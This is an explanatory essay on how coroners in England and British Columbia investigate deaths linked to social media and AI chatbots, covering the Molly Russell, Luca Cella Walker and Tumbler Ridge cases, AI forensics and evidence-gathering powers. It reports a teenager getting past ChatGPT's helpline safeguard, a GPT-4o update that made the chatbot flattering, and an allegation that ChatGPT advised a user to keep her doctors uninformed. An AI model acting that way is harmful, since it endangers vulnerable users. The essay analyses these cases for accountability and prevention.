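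The Independent reported that Molly had saved, shared or liked 16,300 Instagram posts in her last six months, and that 2,100 of them, more than eleven a day, concerned depression, self-harm or suicide. These counts leave out posts she scrolled past, and they don't distinguish posts she looked for from posts recommended to her. Her family argued that Instagram and Pinterest had recommended harmful accounts and posts. Elizabeth Lagone, an executive at Instagram's owner, Meta, said she believed that posts the family thought encouraged suicide had been safe for Molly to see. Judson Hoffman of Pinterest accepted that his company's site was "not safe" when she used it.

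In his concluding remarks, which the Inverness Courier's *Molly Russell inquest* prints in full, Walker reasoned in stages from how the platforms worked to what caused Molly's death. He found that algorithms had sometimes produced "binge periods" of images, video clips and text, some of which Molly had not asked for. These periods were likely to have had a negative effect on her if they involved harmful content. Some posts romanticised self-harm, and others discouraged her from talking to people who might have helped. Molly was already ill with depression and vulnerable because of her age. In those circumstances, he said, the material had likely harmed her mental health and "contributed to her death in a more than minimal way".

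The last phrase comes almost directly from the contribution test. Walker's formal conclusion was that Molly had died by harming herself, at a time when both depression and "the negative effects of online content" were affecting her. It doesn't name a company or mention a breach of duty.

The coroner did not record a suicide. He said he did not "think it would be safe" to leave that conclusion open to himself (O'Sullivan, 2022, *Social media and online suicide content contributed to Molly Russell's death*). The word "safe" comes from the second of the two questions that coroners ask about a possible finding. His published remarks do not explain further, but the most likely reason is the need to prove intention. He was satisfied that Molly Russell had harmed herself, but a finding of suicide also required him to be satisfied that she had meant to die. The finding on contribution did not depend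 on her intention.

Other records classify the death differently. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Molly Russell* (2022), the web page for Walker's PFD report, lists it under suicide. The Chief Coroner stopped categorising such reports in April 2026. National statisticians count a death as intentional self-harm if the narrative clearly describes an intentionally self-inflicted act, even without proof that the person meant to die, so Molly's death could still appear in the suicide figures.

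Walker sent his report to the government and to Meta, Pinterest, Snap and Twitter. He asked the government to consider an independent regulator for online platforms, according to Leigh Day's *Molly Russell coroner calls on social media companies to take action* (2022). He also urged a review of the algorithms and the separation of adults' content from children's, according to LBC's *Senior coroner urges review into children's social media access* (2022).

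### Can a coroner separate one influence from an illness?

The law does not ask the coroner to separate the causes of a death or measure their shares. Illness and online content can both contribute, just as a blood disorder and poor supervision both contributed to the death of the spectator in Somerset. This partly answers a sceptic who might say that Molly's depression led her to the posts and would have led to her death without them. Depressed people may look for depressing material, but a person's vulnerability does not cancel the effect of what happened to them, and may be the reason it was so harmful.

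The recommended posts are the other part of the reply. If Molly had found everything herself, her reading might have been only a symptom of her illness. That explanation is less convincing for posts that an algorithm chose and she had not requested, though the algorithm was probably responding to what she had looked at before. With a chatbot, it would be even harder to separate the influence of the material from the user's illness, because each reply responds to what the user has just typed.

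Tainton raises a more serious difficulty. If making a death more probable is not enough, a coroner has to find that the posts actually contributed to it, and no physical test can distinguish a post that contributed to a decision from one that only made such a decision more likely. In O'Neill's case doctors could at least say what they would have needed to know, such as how far the cancer had spread, but nobody can list the equivalent facts for a state of mind. The psychiatrist in Toogood, who had only medical records, stressed how limited any assessment is after the patient has died.

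Coroners can answer that they infer states of mind all the time, since a conclusion of suicide is an inference about what the dead person intended. But while the act alone can sometimes show that someone meant to die, it cannot show who or what influenced them. To find influence, a coroner also needs evidence of what the person saw, when they saw it and how they responded. Walker had a good deal of evidence on the first two and less on the third. His finding that the posts probably contributed seems reasonable on that evidence, though it is not a measurement of their effect.

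People often read more into a coroner's conclusion than it says. *Social media content contributed to teenager's death* (Dyer, 2022), a BMJ article, described Walker's conclusion as the first British inquest verdict "to blame social media content" for a part in a suicide. Walker had not used the word "blame", and the Act would not have let him decide who was liable. "More than minimal" also covers everything from a small factor to the main one, so a company could fairly complain that the public cannot tell which the coroner meant. A coroner could address this by explaining how strong the evidence was for each cause, but the courts keep telling coroners to be brief, and a two-sentence conclusion leaves little room for that.

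It is a mistake to treat a conclusion that omits online material as a finding that it played no part. Julian Sweeney died in Gloucestershire in 2022, aged 14. His inquest took less than half an hour and relied entirely on written evidence, and its narrative conclusion noted that his family could offer no explanation for a suicide. Solicitors Journal's *Roome v Senior Coroner for Gloucestershire* reports that the High Court quashed the result in July 2026 and ordered a new inquest because the first had not investigated properly. A police officer without training in digital forensics had looked through Julian's phone by hand, and the police did not know about two of his TikTok accounts. The judges did not find that anything online had contributed to his death, and they thought that some of his mother's assertions verged on speculation.

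### The British Columbia verdict

In British Columbia, a verdict consists of the jury's findings of fact, its recommendations, and any comments by the coroner. Jurors certify their findings only to the extent that the evidence has proved them, and a majority is enough. If they cannot agree on a verdict, the coroner may record any facts that a majority accepted.

The printed verdict has less space for explanation than an English record. The BC Coroners Service's *Verdict at Coroner's Inquest* (2026) gives the result of a nine-day hearing in November 2026 into the death of Chase de Balinhard, a 15-year-old whom police shot in Surrey in February 2025. It states the date, place and medical cause of death, then classifies the death as accidental, homicide, natural, suicide or undetermined. The jury chose homicide, which a printed note describes as "a neutral term that does not imply fault or blame".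 In England the nearest conclusions are lawful and unlawful killing, and a jury would have had to decide whether the law justified the shooting before choosing either.

The form has no space for a narrative, so most of what the jurors learned appears in their 11 recommendations, each of which begins with the word "Consider". They asked health authorities to consider whether staff could find a young person's crisis plan quickly in an emergency, and governments to consider making pellet guns look less like real ones. Other recommendations concern support for autistic children, police drones and trust between officers and pupils. The jurors did not say in their verdict whether a missing crisis plan or a realistic pellet gun contributed to Chase's death. They did not have to decide, because the statute lets jurors make recommendations about any matter arising out of the inquest.

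In the same way, a British Columbia jury could classify a death involving a chatbot as a suicide and recommend better safeguards, without having to separate the chatbot's influence from illness and circumstance. That would avoid the hardest question in the Molly Russell inquest and might produce more specific advice, since jurors can direct each recommendation to a particular body. But the company could truthfully say that no jury had found that its product contributed to the death.

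## How could an inquiry show what an AI system contributed?

The Winchester inquest heard that ChatGPT had answered a boy's questions about suicide hours before he died, but no published account reports a decision by the coroner on whether those answers contributed to his death. To decide this, an inquiry would need records that only the company holds. Some obvious tests, such as asking the chatbot the same questions again, would help less than people might expect.

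### The inquest into Luca Cella Walker

Luca Cella Walker, a 16-year-old from Yateley in Hampshire, died on 4 May 2025, and Winchester Coroner's Court heard his inquest on 31 March 2026. The Guardian's *Teenager died after asking ChatGPT* (2026) reports that police examined his phone and found he had been asking ChatGPT about suicide at about 12.30 am. Particle.news' *Inquest Says Teen Bypassed ChatGPT Safeguards Before Suicide*, a short summary of the hearing, reports that they also found 14 farewell messages to family and friends. His parents told the court they had known nothing about his mental health struggles.

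Detective Sergeant Garry Knight, who investigated the death, said that ChatGPT has a built-in message directing people to organisations such as Samaritans, but that Luca got past it and the chatbot then answered. The coroner, Christopher Wilkinson, thought ChatGPT seemed to apply "an element of worry" to such questions, but added that "it certainly doesn't stop the conversation".

Wilkinson recorded a suicide. He had heard that a "bully or be bullied" culture at Luca's former school was a formative factor in his difficulties, and he noted that the earlier death of another student had affected Luca. The OECD's *Teenager Dies by Suicide After ChatGPT Provides Harmful Advice* (2026) goes further than Wilkinson reportedly did. Its software-written text states that the chatbot's failure to block harmful information "directly contributed to his death", and treats the fact that the death followed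 the conversation as proof of a causal link. The bullying and the other student's death also came before Luca's death, so an inquiry would need a better reason than the order of events to single out the chatbot.

It is unclear whether Wilkinson sent a PFD report. The Guardian reported that he was concerned about the impact of AI software but felt unable to act because of its growing scope. Particle.news reported him saying that he could not mandate changes. No coroner can, and this would not have prevented him from writing a report. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Reports to Prevent Future Deaths (PFD reports)* describes reporting as a duty once a coroner has identified a risk of future deaths, and OpenAI seems to have some power to reduce this risk. In May 2026 the Judiciary's list of reports on similar deaths did not include one on Luca's, but its newest entry dated from February,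 before the inquest, and the Chief Coroner stopped categorising new reports in April.

### The links between a conversation and a death

Aviation accident investigators usually look beyond the pilot's mistake to the conditions in the cockpit, the supervision and the airline's own decisions. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) adapts this approach to AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with some independence. It sorts possible causes into three groups. System factors are choices the developer made before anybody used the product, such as the training data, training method, standing instructions and surrounding software. Contextual factors are the particular task, tools and information the system had. Cognitive errors are flaws in what the system then did, and they usually arise from the other two groups.

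Ezell and colleagues use the word "cognitive" to classify visible mistakes by the stage at which something went wrong: observation, understanding, decision-making or action. The word does not imply that the system has a mind. A chatbot's reply might take no account of a warning that the user gave an hour earlier, which would be a failure of observation. Or the reply might acknowledge the warning and then supply the dangerous information anyway, which looks more like a failure of decision-making. The distinction is useful because the two faults call for different repairs.

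The framework covers only the AI system, but a death also involves a person with a history, and usually other people who might have helped. An inquiry into an AI-linked death would therefore have to examine that history and what those other people did as well.

| Link | What the inquiry asks | Evidence it needs | Who usually holds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's state | What was the person already thinking and intending? | Medical notes, messages, witnesses, earlier chats | Doctors, family, police, provider |
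| The output | What did the system write, and how did the user respond? | Chat log with times; other activity on the phone | Provider; sometimes police |
| The safeguard | Did any protection detect the danger, and what happened next? | Safety flags, alerts, reviewers' decisions | Provider |
| Design and release | Why did the system behave this way, and who approved it? | Model version, system instructions, change logs, internal tests | Provider |
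| Other people's chances | Who could have stepped in, and what did they know? | Witnesses, care records, records of any alert | Family, services, provider |

Two sides can read the same conversations and reach opposite conclusions, as OpenAI and Adam Raine's parents have done. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports the company's argument that a "full reading of his chat history" shows ChatGPT did not cause his death. OpenAI said Adam described in the chats having had recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before he used ChatGPT. If so, this is important evidence about his mental state, but it would not rule out a contribution from ChatGPT.

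The timing of events can help separate a person's existing intention from a chatbot's influence. If Luca wrote his farewell messages before he opened ChatGPT that night, it is harder to argue that the chatbot influenced his decision to die, though it might still have contributed to what happened afterwards. If he wrote them later, the argument that it influenced his decision is stronger, but still unproved. Published accounts do not give the order, but his phone probably recorded it.

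The inquest into the death of Leo Barber, the 16-year-old whose coroner wrote to Google, gives an idea of how an inquiry can connect online material with a decision to die by suicide. The coroner, Gritt, accepted that Leo was probably already having suicidal thoughts when he joined a website where people discussed suicide, and he saw no posts that expressly urged Leo to die. But Gritt had read Leo's posts and the replies, which did not discourage the decision itself. He found that the site had probably reinforced that decision and so contributed to the death. A chat log, the provider's stored record of a user's exchange with a chatbot, could support the same kind of reasoning, and might support it better, since every reply in it addressed one person.

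A chat log is of little use if nobody knows how the person died. In July 2024, Charlotte Leader, a 23-year-old from Bolton, asked ChatGPT for help in her last recorded messages. Particle.news' *Coroner Leaves Cause Unresolved in Bolton Woman's Death* reports that a pathologist could not determine how she died and that the inquest ended in an open conclusion, meaning there was not enough evidence to support any other. Her messages may show a good deal about how alone she was, but they cannot show what ChatGPT's replies contributed to her death.

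Asking whether the safeguard worked raises several questions, because large providers use several protections. The model itself may decline to answer or suggest a helpline. Sidhu and colleagues also describe filters that screen messages and replies as they are sent, slower software that re-examines the conversations those filters flag, and periodic checks of stored logs. Any of these protections might act while the others miss the danger, and each can leave its own record.

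OpenAI says that ChatGPT directed Adam Raine to seek help more than 100 times. That is evidence that one protection acted repeatedly, but it also means that the conversations kept going after those warnings. An inquiry would want to know whether any of this reached another layer of protection or a human reviewer. If no flag was raised, that would need explaining too. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of faults in commercial AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3 per cent of the incidents. Most of those faults presumably did not resemble a user in crisis, but the figure is a reason not to treat an absence of alerts as proof that nothing was wrong.

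The inquest into the death of Arthur Soames, a 19-year-old student with a gambling disorder, found that the gambling operator he used had not identified his risk of harm, according to *Inquest into death of 19-year-old student Arthur Soames* (2026) by the solicitors' firm Leigh Day. An inquiry could make a similar finding about a chatbot company that failed to identify a user at risk, although the signs would be in the user's words rather than in a pattern of bets.

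What an AI system contributed to a death can depend on the exact model version. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT too flattering and agreeable. The company withdrew it about a week later, as Lawdragon's *The Attorney Who's Been Ahead of Big Tech for Decades* (2026) recounts. Adam Raine had died about two weeks before the release, so the update cannot explain his death. Luca died nine days after it. His last conversation probably took place after OpenAI had restored the older version, but he could have used the flattering one in the preceding days. Press accounts of his inquest don't mention the version, and an inquiry that guessed might blame a fault he never encountered.

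Even with the right version of a model, it can be hard to find out why it behaved as it did. OpenAI said that several changes had each looked beneficial but might together have caused the excessive agreeableness. An investigator would need the log of what the developer changed between versions and the tests the company ran on the combined changes. The investigator would also need the system prompt, or standing instructions, because the developer can change it without retraining the model. In May 2025 a change to the system prompt of Grok, xAI's chatbot, led it to bring up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations.

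An inquiry into who approved a release, and on what evidence, has to examine people's decisions. A Canadian mother's lawsuit alleges that OpenAI released GPT-4o without proper testing and that its systems failed to intervene over 18 months as her 24-year-old daughter talked about suicide, according to IBTimes UK's *Lawsuit Claims Sam Altman Rushed GPT-4o To Market Without Proper Testing* (2026). To check these allegations, an inquiry would need the pre-launch test results, any objections from staff, and the record of the decision, because a transcript of the daughter's chats could not prove that the release was rushed.

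The inquest into Leo Barber's death found that mental health services had missed an opportunity to prevent it, according to *Inquest into self-inflicted death of 16-year-old Leo Barber finds missed opportunity* (2025), from his family's barristers at Garden Court North. It also found that a website had contributed, so finding fault with his care did not rule out a contribution from the website. An AI system's output can also reduce other people's chances to help. Bowen Wan probably died of severe uncontrolled seizures, according to *Seattle Woman Died After Following ChatGPT's Medical Advice* (Cara, 2026), and her parents allege that ChatGPT advised her to keep her doctors uninformed. If the allegation is true, an inquiry should not conclude from her doctors' inaction that they had a fair chance to act.

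### What an investigator can reach

Most of the evidence in the table belongs to the provider, and how much an investigator can conclude depends on how much of it they can reach. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) starts from this point. It uses "AI forensics" to mean investigating an AI system after an incident, to a standard that would survive a challenge in court. An investigator with white-box access has the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), its training data and its development records. An investigator with grey-box access has the logs, system instructions and other records of how a business used the model, but not the model itself. With black-box access, an investigator sees only what went in, what came out and when.

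They illustrate this with an invented financial firm whose AI assistant starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product. The company that made the model has white-box access and traces the behaviour to corrupted training examples with high confidence. The firm, working from its own logs, can show that a suspicious entry in its document store does not reproduce the behaviour by itself, which supports a finding of medium confidence. A regulator that can only test the system from outside can show that it behaves harmfully, but not whether the fault lies in the model or in what the firm fed it. The regulator also discovers that the model has changed since the incident, and its finding has low confidence.

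A coroner who has only the dead person's phone is in much the same position as the regulator, except that the phone may hold the actual conversation. That can be enough to establish what the chatbot wrote. A coroner can find that a reply contributed to a death without knowing which training method produced it, because the contribution test concerns the effect of the words on the person who read them. The missing records matter more for prevention, since a coroner who can't explain the reply can tell the company little about how to prevent similar ones.

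Investigators should begin with whatever will vanish soonest. Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose this order for AI systems, from the least durable evidence to the most:

1. the working memory of the chips that compute a reply
2. the complete text given to the model for that reply, including system instructions and retrieved material
3. data passing over the network, including requests to other software
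4. the memory of the servers that run the system
5. logs of requests and replies
6. the store of documents from which the system retrieves information
7. records of an agent's actions, and its saved memory
8. the model's weights
9. the training data and the history of how the developer built the model

By the time a coroner hears of a death, the first four items will almost certainly be gone unless the company arranged in advance to save them. The text in the second item is the most serious loss, because it shows what the model was responding to and the user never sees all of it. The weights and training data last longest and often explain the most about where a fault came from, but an outsider is least likely to get them.

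Logs last longer than the contents of a chip, but many would not last until an inquest. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic, the maker of the chatbot Claude, kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years when it detected a breach of its rules. Some business customers can arrange for AI companies to store nothing. Ezell and colleagues suggest that companies keep complete logs for an initial period and extend it if an investigation is needed. For a death, this would work only if someone told the company before the initial period ended.

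Julian Sweeney's case suggests that inquiries will often lack a complete record of what a system showed someone. TikTok told the High Court that, under its normal retention policy, it had deleted some categories of data about his behaviour on the app before it learned that he had died. Warby and Williams (2026), in *R (Roome) v Senior Coroner for Gloucestershire*, record that his mother first asked for access in 2024, two years after his death. The company still had lists of videos he had liked and records of when he logged in, but some of the links he had opened no longer worked. The new inquest may establish that he used the app about 30 times a day but not everything it showed him.

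Some models also write out intermediate reasoning before they reply, and a provider may have kept it. That text could show, for instance, that a model recorded a sign of danger and answered anyway. Ezell and colleagues caution that such text doesn't always reflect how the model reached its answer, so investigators should treat it as a clue.

A court may also need specialists to interpret the technical evidence. At the inquest into the death of a man hit by several Jubilee Line trains in London, jurors heard about drivers who had not seen him or had not braked. Leigh Day reports that the Rail Accident Investigation Branch, a specialist body, found that automatic operation may have reduced the first driver's attention. Dehghantanha and Homayoun acknowledge that AI investigators lack comparable standards, tools and training. Nobody has tested their procedure on a collection of real cases.

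### Why re-running a conversation is weak evidence

Retyping the dead person's messages into the chatbot could give misleading results, even if every message were exact. Chatbots normally pick each next piece of text partly at random, so the same question can produce a helpline number one time and a dangerous answer the next. The company may have since updated or withdrawn the model. It may also send messages to different models under the same product name without telling the user.

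The investigator's new account would also lack the dead person's history. Some chatbots carry information from one conversation into the next, and a reply late in a long exchange depends on what came before it. A safeguard might work on an isolated message from a new user and fail on the same words after months of intimate conversation, or the reverse. The dead person was also responding to particular replies, so if the chatbot answers the third message differently, the real fourth message no longer follows, and the investigator is no longer reproducing the original conversation.

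A provider can do much better by loading the same version with the same settings and the full original text, and generating only the reply in question. But outsiders would have to trust that the company had loaded the right version. Dehghantanha and Homayoun therefore call for "model version attestation", a verifiable and dated record that ties a piece of behaviour to the model, settings and retrieved material that produced it. They describe this as a missing capability. Without it, an outside investigator usually has to assume that the model under examination is the one that caused the harm.

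### An invented example: 12 failures in 100 replays

Suppose a man dies after a long exchange with a chatbot. The company has kept the version he used and the full text up to the message at which a safeguard should have ended the exchange. Investigators use these to generate the next reply 100 times, and the safeguard fails 12 times. Real replays would seldom be this straightforward.

The test estimates how often the safeguard fails in that exact situation. With 100 trials, the estimate is somewhat uncertain, and a standard 95 per cent interval runs from about 7 to 20 per cent. A company that had thought the failure impossible would have to reconsider. If it could have run the same test before release, the result also suggests that it could have found the problem.

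If the log of the man's own conversation survives and shows that the safeguard failed, the 88 successful replays do not change that. If the log is lost, the best estimate from the replays alone is a 12 per cent chance that the safeguard failed that night. That is far short of "more likely than not", so a coroner could not find on this evidence that it had failed. The result might still be a good reason to send a warning.

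Now suppose that the investigators run the previous version of the model in the same way and its safeguard fails in 3 of 100 replays. This would not be enough to establish that the update probably caused the failure in the man's conversation. The new version failed 9 more times, but that means the update caused three-quarters of its 12 failures only if any conversation in which the old version failed would also have gone wrong with the new one. The sample is also too small. The new version's failure rate could plausibly be anything from slightly above the old one's to nearly 14 times as high, so the update's share of the failures could be anywhere from about 14 to 93 per cent. Several thousand replays would narrow the range, and a provider could run them cheaply.

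Replays can't show that the reply contributed to the death, however many are run, because they don't involve the man. They can't show whether he read the reply, believed it, had already decided what to do, or would have done the same if the conversation had ended. To find that out, investigators would have to examine his messages and movements and talk to the people who knew him.

### One death and the death rate

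An inquest investigates one death, whereas someone responsible for a product's safety asks whether it raises or lowers the number of deaths among its users. A product can contribute to some deaths and still lower the total. In another invented example, ten people in a group of users would have died by suicide without the chatbot. With it, five of the ten find help through it and live, but three other people die who would otherwise have survived, so eight die instead of ten. Eight careful inquests could correctly find that the chatbot contributed to three deaths, but readers of their conclusions could not tell that it had prevented five, because inquests are not held for survivors.

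Inquests could also miss a real contribution. A product could slightly increase the risk of death for millions of people without leaving strong enough evidence in any one case for a coroner to find that it contributed. Dozens of inquests would then end with no finding against it while the death rate rose.

The log of the dead person's conversation, with its times and the surrounding evidence about their life, is the best evidence for an inquest. But it is only one example, so investigators asking whether the system is safe also need results from many users or many trials. Tests on prepared questions can provide some of this evidence. *Parents suing OpenAI and Sam Altman allege ChatGPT coached their 16-year-old* (O'Brien and Ortutay, 2025) describes a study of three popular chatbots, which generally avoided answering the questions about suicide that posed the highest risk. EMARKETER's *New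 OpenAI lawsuit puts ChatGPT Health under scrutiny* mentions a study that found OpenAI's health product responded inconsistently in mental health crises and failed to recommend hospital care in more than half of the cases that warranted it. Both studies measured what chatbots wrote, and neither could show how many people lived or died as a result.

Measuring a safeguard's effect on deaths directly would require following millions of people. About 15 in every 100,000 Americans die by suicide each year. Suppose a company gave an improved safeguard to some users before others, and it cut suicides by 10 per cent. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance, researchers would need to follow roughly ten million people in each group for a year, which would mean about 1,500 deaths in the group without the improvement. Only the largest providers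 have that many users. They already release changes in stages, and those releases could supply some of the comparisons if the providers recorded exactly who received each change and when.

Studying near misses would provide answers sooner, since far more people come close to harm than die. Sidhu and colleagues found that AI has no widely adopted system for collecting them, although other high-risk industries routinely do this. Researchers would also have to agree on how to count incidents. If one faulty update affects a thousand vulnerable people, it could be recorded as one incident or a thousand, and the resulting rates can't be compared.

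## How does a coroner compel evidence, and does that power reach an AI company?

A coroner can compel evidence from almost anyone in the same country, but the company that holds a chatbot's records is usually in California. Coroners in London and British Columbia have both run into that limit on their powers.

### Notices in England and Wales

In England and Wales a coroner compels evidence by sending a notice under Schedule 5 to the *Coroners and Justice Act 2009*. The official template, *Notice requiring evidence to be given or produced* (2025), has a tick-box for each kind of demand: a written statement, documents, things to inspect or test, and attendance at the inquest. A coroner can send a notice to a company elsewhere in England and Wales, but it covers only what the recipient holds or has a right to possess. A British subsidiary that markets a chatbot may have no right to the chat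 logs its American parent stores, so a valid notice to the subsidiary could fail to obtain them.

Anyone who receives a notice can object that they cannot comply or that it would be unreasonable to make them. The same coroner decides the objection and, if the person claims the demand is unreasonable, must consider how important the information is likely to be. The coroner cannot demand anything that a civil court in England and Wales could not, so a lawyer's confidential advice to a client is protected. The government can also withhold documents if releasing them would damage the public interest.

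Confidentiality alone is a weak ground for refusing a coroner's notice. Machover's *Binding the Crown* describes a High Court case in which the tax authority, HMRC, had to comply with a Liverpool coroner's notice although a statute bound its staff to secrecy. An AI company based in England could hardly refuse one by citing its privacy policy.

A person who fails to comply without a reasonable excuse faces a fine of up to £1,000. vLex's *Coronial Castigation* reports that English coroners issued two such fines within two months, one to an NHS trust and the other to the clinical lead of a therapeutic community. Deliberately hiding or destroying a relevant document is a crime under Schedule 6. These penalties probably work well on hospitals, which have local reputations to protect and will meet the same coroner again. They are a much weaker threat to a technology company abroad.

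Parliament also approved a power for coroners, with the Chief Coroner's authorisation, to enter and search premises and seize evidence, but no government has brought it into force. It would let a coroner demand any electronic information accessible from the premises, in readable form. At an American company's London office, that might include records on a server in the United States.

### Summonses in British Columbia

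Under British Columbia's *Coroners Act*, a coroner investigating a death may inspect, copy and seize any relevant records. Anyone who has such records must hand them over promptly, despite any claim of confidentiality, unless the records contain a lawyer's privileged advice or belong to an officer of the provincial legislature. For the inquest, section 32 allows the coroner to summon any person to testify, in person or electronically, and to produce information in their possession or control. Families and other participants can ask the coroner to summon a particular witness.

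If a company ignores the summons, the coroner can ask the province's Supreme Court to order the company's directors and officers to make it comply, and anyone who still refuses may be in contempt of court. Refusing or neglecting to supply information to a coroner is also an offence. Together these are a much stronger threat than a £1,000 fine, but only to people within the court's reach.

The Act protects physical evidence from the moment of death, without any notice from a coroner. Anyone who has reason to believe that a person died violently must leave the body where it is, along with any wrecked vehicle or device that may contain it, until a coroner allows them to move it. Chat logs have no such protection, so the company's normal deletion schedule continues while the coroner decides what to request.

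### The Ofcom route for children

Section 101 of the *Online Safety Act 2023* created a separate route for evidence about children's lives online. The route opened on 1 April 2024, eighteen months after Molly Russell's inquest ended. The coroner sends the Schedule 5 notice to Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, instead of to the company. Ofcom then uses its own power to demand the information from the online service and passes what it gets to the coroner.

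*Guidance No.46* (2025), by the current Chief Coroner, Alexia Durran, explains how to use the route. Ofcom can ask what the child saw, how the service came to show it to them, and what the child did with it, including whether they paused on an image or enlarged it. It can also ask about a living person's account if, for example, that person had bullied the child.

The main advantage of going through Ofcom rather than issuing an ordinary notice is the penalty, since Ofcom can fine a service up to £18 million or 10 per cent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Ofcom's staff also know the industry well enough to help a coroner ask useful questions. Durran suggests that a description of how a recommendation system works might help a coroner more than its code.

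By the time a coroner asks for data, the company may have deleted them. Since 30 September 2025, section 124 of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has required Ofcom to send a data preservation notice to an online service if a coroner investigating a child's death asks for one. The coroner can ask before knowing whether the data matter, and supplies the child's name and date of birth, any known email addresses and the names of the services concerned. Each service must then keep whatever it holds on the child for a year, which the coroner can extend by up to six months at a time, as often as necessary.

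Durran advises coroners to ask the family about the child's internet use whenever they cannot rule out its relevance, and to ask early because some services delete data very quickly. A notice can still fail if the child had an account that nobody in the family knew about, or deleted the content. The service may also delete the data when the year ends if the coroner forgets to extend the notice.

The coroner must also think to name the right service. The law allows ministers to list kinds of service that would get a notice after every request, but they had not done so when Durran wrote her guidance. If the parents did not know that their child was talking to a chatbot, the company behind it would probably never receive a notice.

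Coroners have used the preservation power far more than the power to obtain data. Ofcom's published reply, *Freedom of Information request* (2026), counts 119 preservation requests from 18 coroner areas between 30 September 2025 and 29 May 2026, with none in April or May. Over the longer period from April 2024, coroners made only 13 requests for the data itself. The first four concerned one investigation, according to Ofcom's *section 101 powers*, so the 13 requests cover ten deaths at most.

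### Leo Barber and the missing Google data

The inquest into Leo Barber's death shows how the Ofcom route can fail. The coroner found that a website had reinforced the 16-year-old's decision to die. Leo died in November 2023, and the inquest ended on 18 September 2025, twelve days before the preservation duty began.

Leo had registered on the website with a Gmail address and used the site on an Android phone, so the coroner, Gritt, wanted evidence from Google about Leo's online activity. Gritt sent Ofcom a notice asking it to use its section 101 power, but Google supplied nothing through this procedure. As Gritt understood Google's position, the data belonged to Google LLC, which is in the United States and outside the jurisdiction of England and Wales, and American law forbade it to comply. Gritt took no view on whether Google was right about the law.

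Police could investigate Leo's online activity only because his parents could give them what they believed to be his usernames and passwords. Gritt called this "happenstance" and wrote that his investigation would otherwise have been "frustrated and incomplete in respect of a matter of grave concern". Leo's posts showed that he had read other material on the site, but even with the passwords, the inquest heard no evidence of what it was.

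In October 2025 Gritt sent a PFD report to Google UK & Ireland. He was worried that vulnerable people could still reach such material and that other inquests might fail for lack of evidence. He argued that inquests together reduce the risk of future deaths, so anything that hinders them adds to that risk. Google had until 4 December 2025 to reply. The text of the judiciary's web page on the report includes no reply.

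Ofcom's figures, by contrast, show a response to every information notice it had sent, where a response means one that supplied the information in full or in part. The figures include one request from South London in 2025, which is almost certainly Gritt's. Google may have given Ofcom something that did not concern Leo's activity, or Ofcom may have counted an explanation as a response. Either way, a 100% response rate does not show that coroners got what they needed.

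### Are chatbots covered, and what is left for adults?

Ofcom clearly regulates some of Google's services, but with a chatbot, a coroner would first have to establish that the Ofcom route applied. The Online Safety Act mainly covers search services, sites that publish pornography, and services on which users encounter one another's content. A chatbot that only writes replies to one person fits none of these descriptions. One that also searches the web or lets users share conversations may fall under the Act because of those features, but its provider could argue that a private conversation did not use them.

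Kangs Solicitors gives a longer list of the people to whom Ofcom can send information notices, ending with anyone who appears to hold, or be able to obtain, information that Ofcom needs. That wording might cover any chatbot company. But Durran describes the coroner's route as a way to get information about a child's use of a regulated service, so a coroner would be unwise to rely on the broader reading.

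Ofcom can use section 101 to gather material for a report to a coroner only if the person who died was a child. It can write a report to help a coroner investigating a death at any age, but it had not produced any by mid-2026. If Luca Cella Walker had been 18 instead of 16, his coroner could still have sent OpenAI an ordinary notice backed by a £1,000 fine, asked the company to help voluntarily, or relied on what the police found on the phone.

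The conversation may be on the phone, but a coroner who also needed the company's internal records for an adult's inquest would depend on the company to provide them voluntarily.

### The Tumbler Ridge shootings

On 10 February 2026 Jesse Van Rootselaar, who was 18, shot dead her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at their home in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia. She then killed five students and a teacher's aide at the local secondary school before killing herself.

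OpenAI's safety system had flagged her ChatGPT account for conversations involving gun violence, and the company closed the account in June 2025 without telling the police. She opened a second account and went on using the chatbot. The plaintiffs' central allegation, reported in McIntyre (2026), *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*, is that two employees who reviewed the account believed she posed a credible threat of serious physical harm and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities. OpenAI has said it concluded that the threat did not meet its threshold for notifying the police. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not done so.

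On 3 March the province's chief coroner, Jatinder Baidwan, ordered an inquest into all nine deaths. He could choose whether to hold one because none of the nine died in police custody. In BC Coroners Service's *Chief coroner's statement on Tumbler Ridge* (2026), he cited a responsibility to reinforce public confidence after a national debate about mental health and gaps in support. According to CFJC Today's *Focus on mental health, public safety at inquest into Tumbler Ridge, B.C* (2026), the inquest will also consider how the killer got her guns and how online platforms and AI companies share information with the police.

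Baidwan told reporters that he had no power to compel OpenAI, an American firm, to take part. He expected it to co-operate anyway, because most businesses see co-operation as in their interests. Section 32 of the Coroners Act does not mention nationality, so he could presumably send OpenAI a summons. Enforcing it would be difficult, because a court in Vancouver has little power over managers in San Francisco.

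Co-operation looks less likely now than it did in March. In September the province's attorney general, Niki Sharma, said that OpenAI had refused the government's request for the shooter's chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*). The province was suing OpenAI by then, so the refusal is poor evidence of how the company would respond to a coroner. But an inquest is public, and anything OpenAI gave the jurors would normally reach the plaintiffs too.

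OpenAI's employees would have their own reason not to testify. A witness at a British Columbia inquest must answer even questions that could incriminate them or make them liable. The Act bars anyone from using those answers against them in other proceedings, except to prosecute perjury, much like the protection for statements given to accident investigators. But a provincial statute cannot bind a court in California, where the lawsuits are, so a careful lawyer would tell an employee who had reviewed the account not to volunteer.

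### Why the families are suing in California

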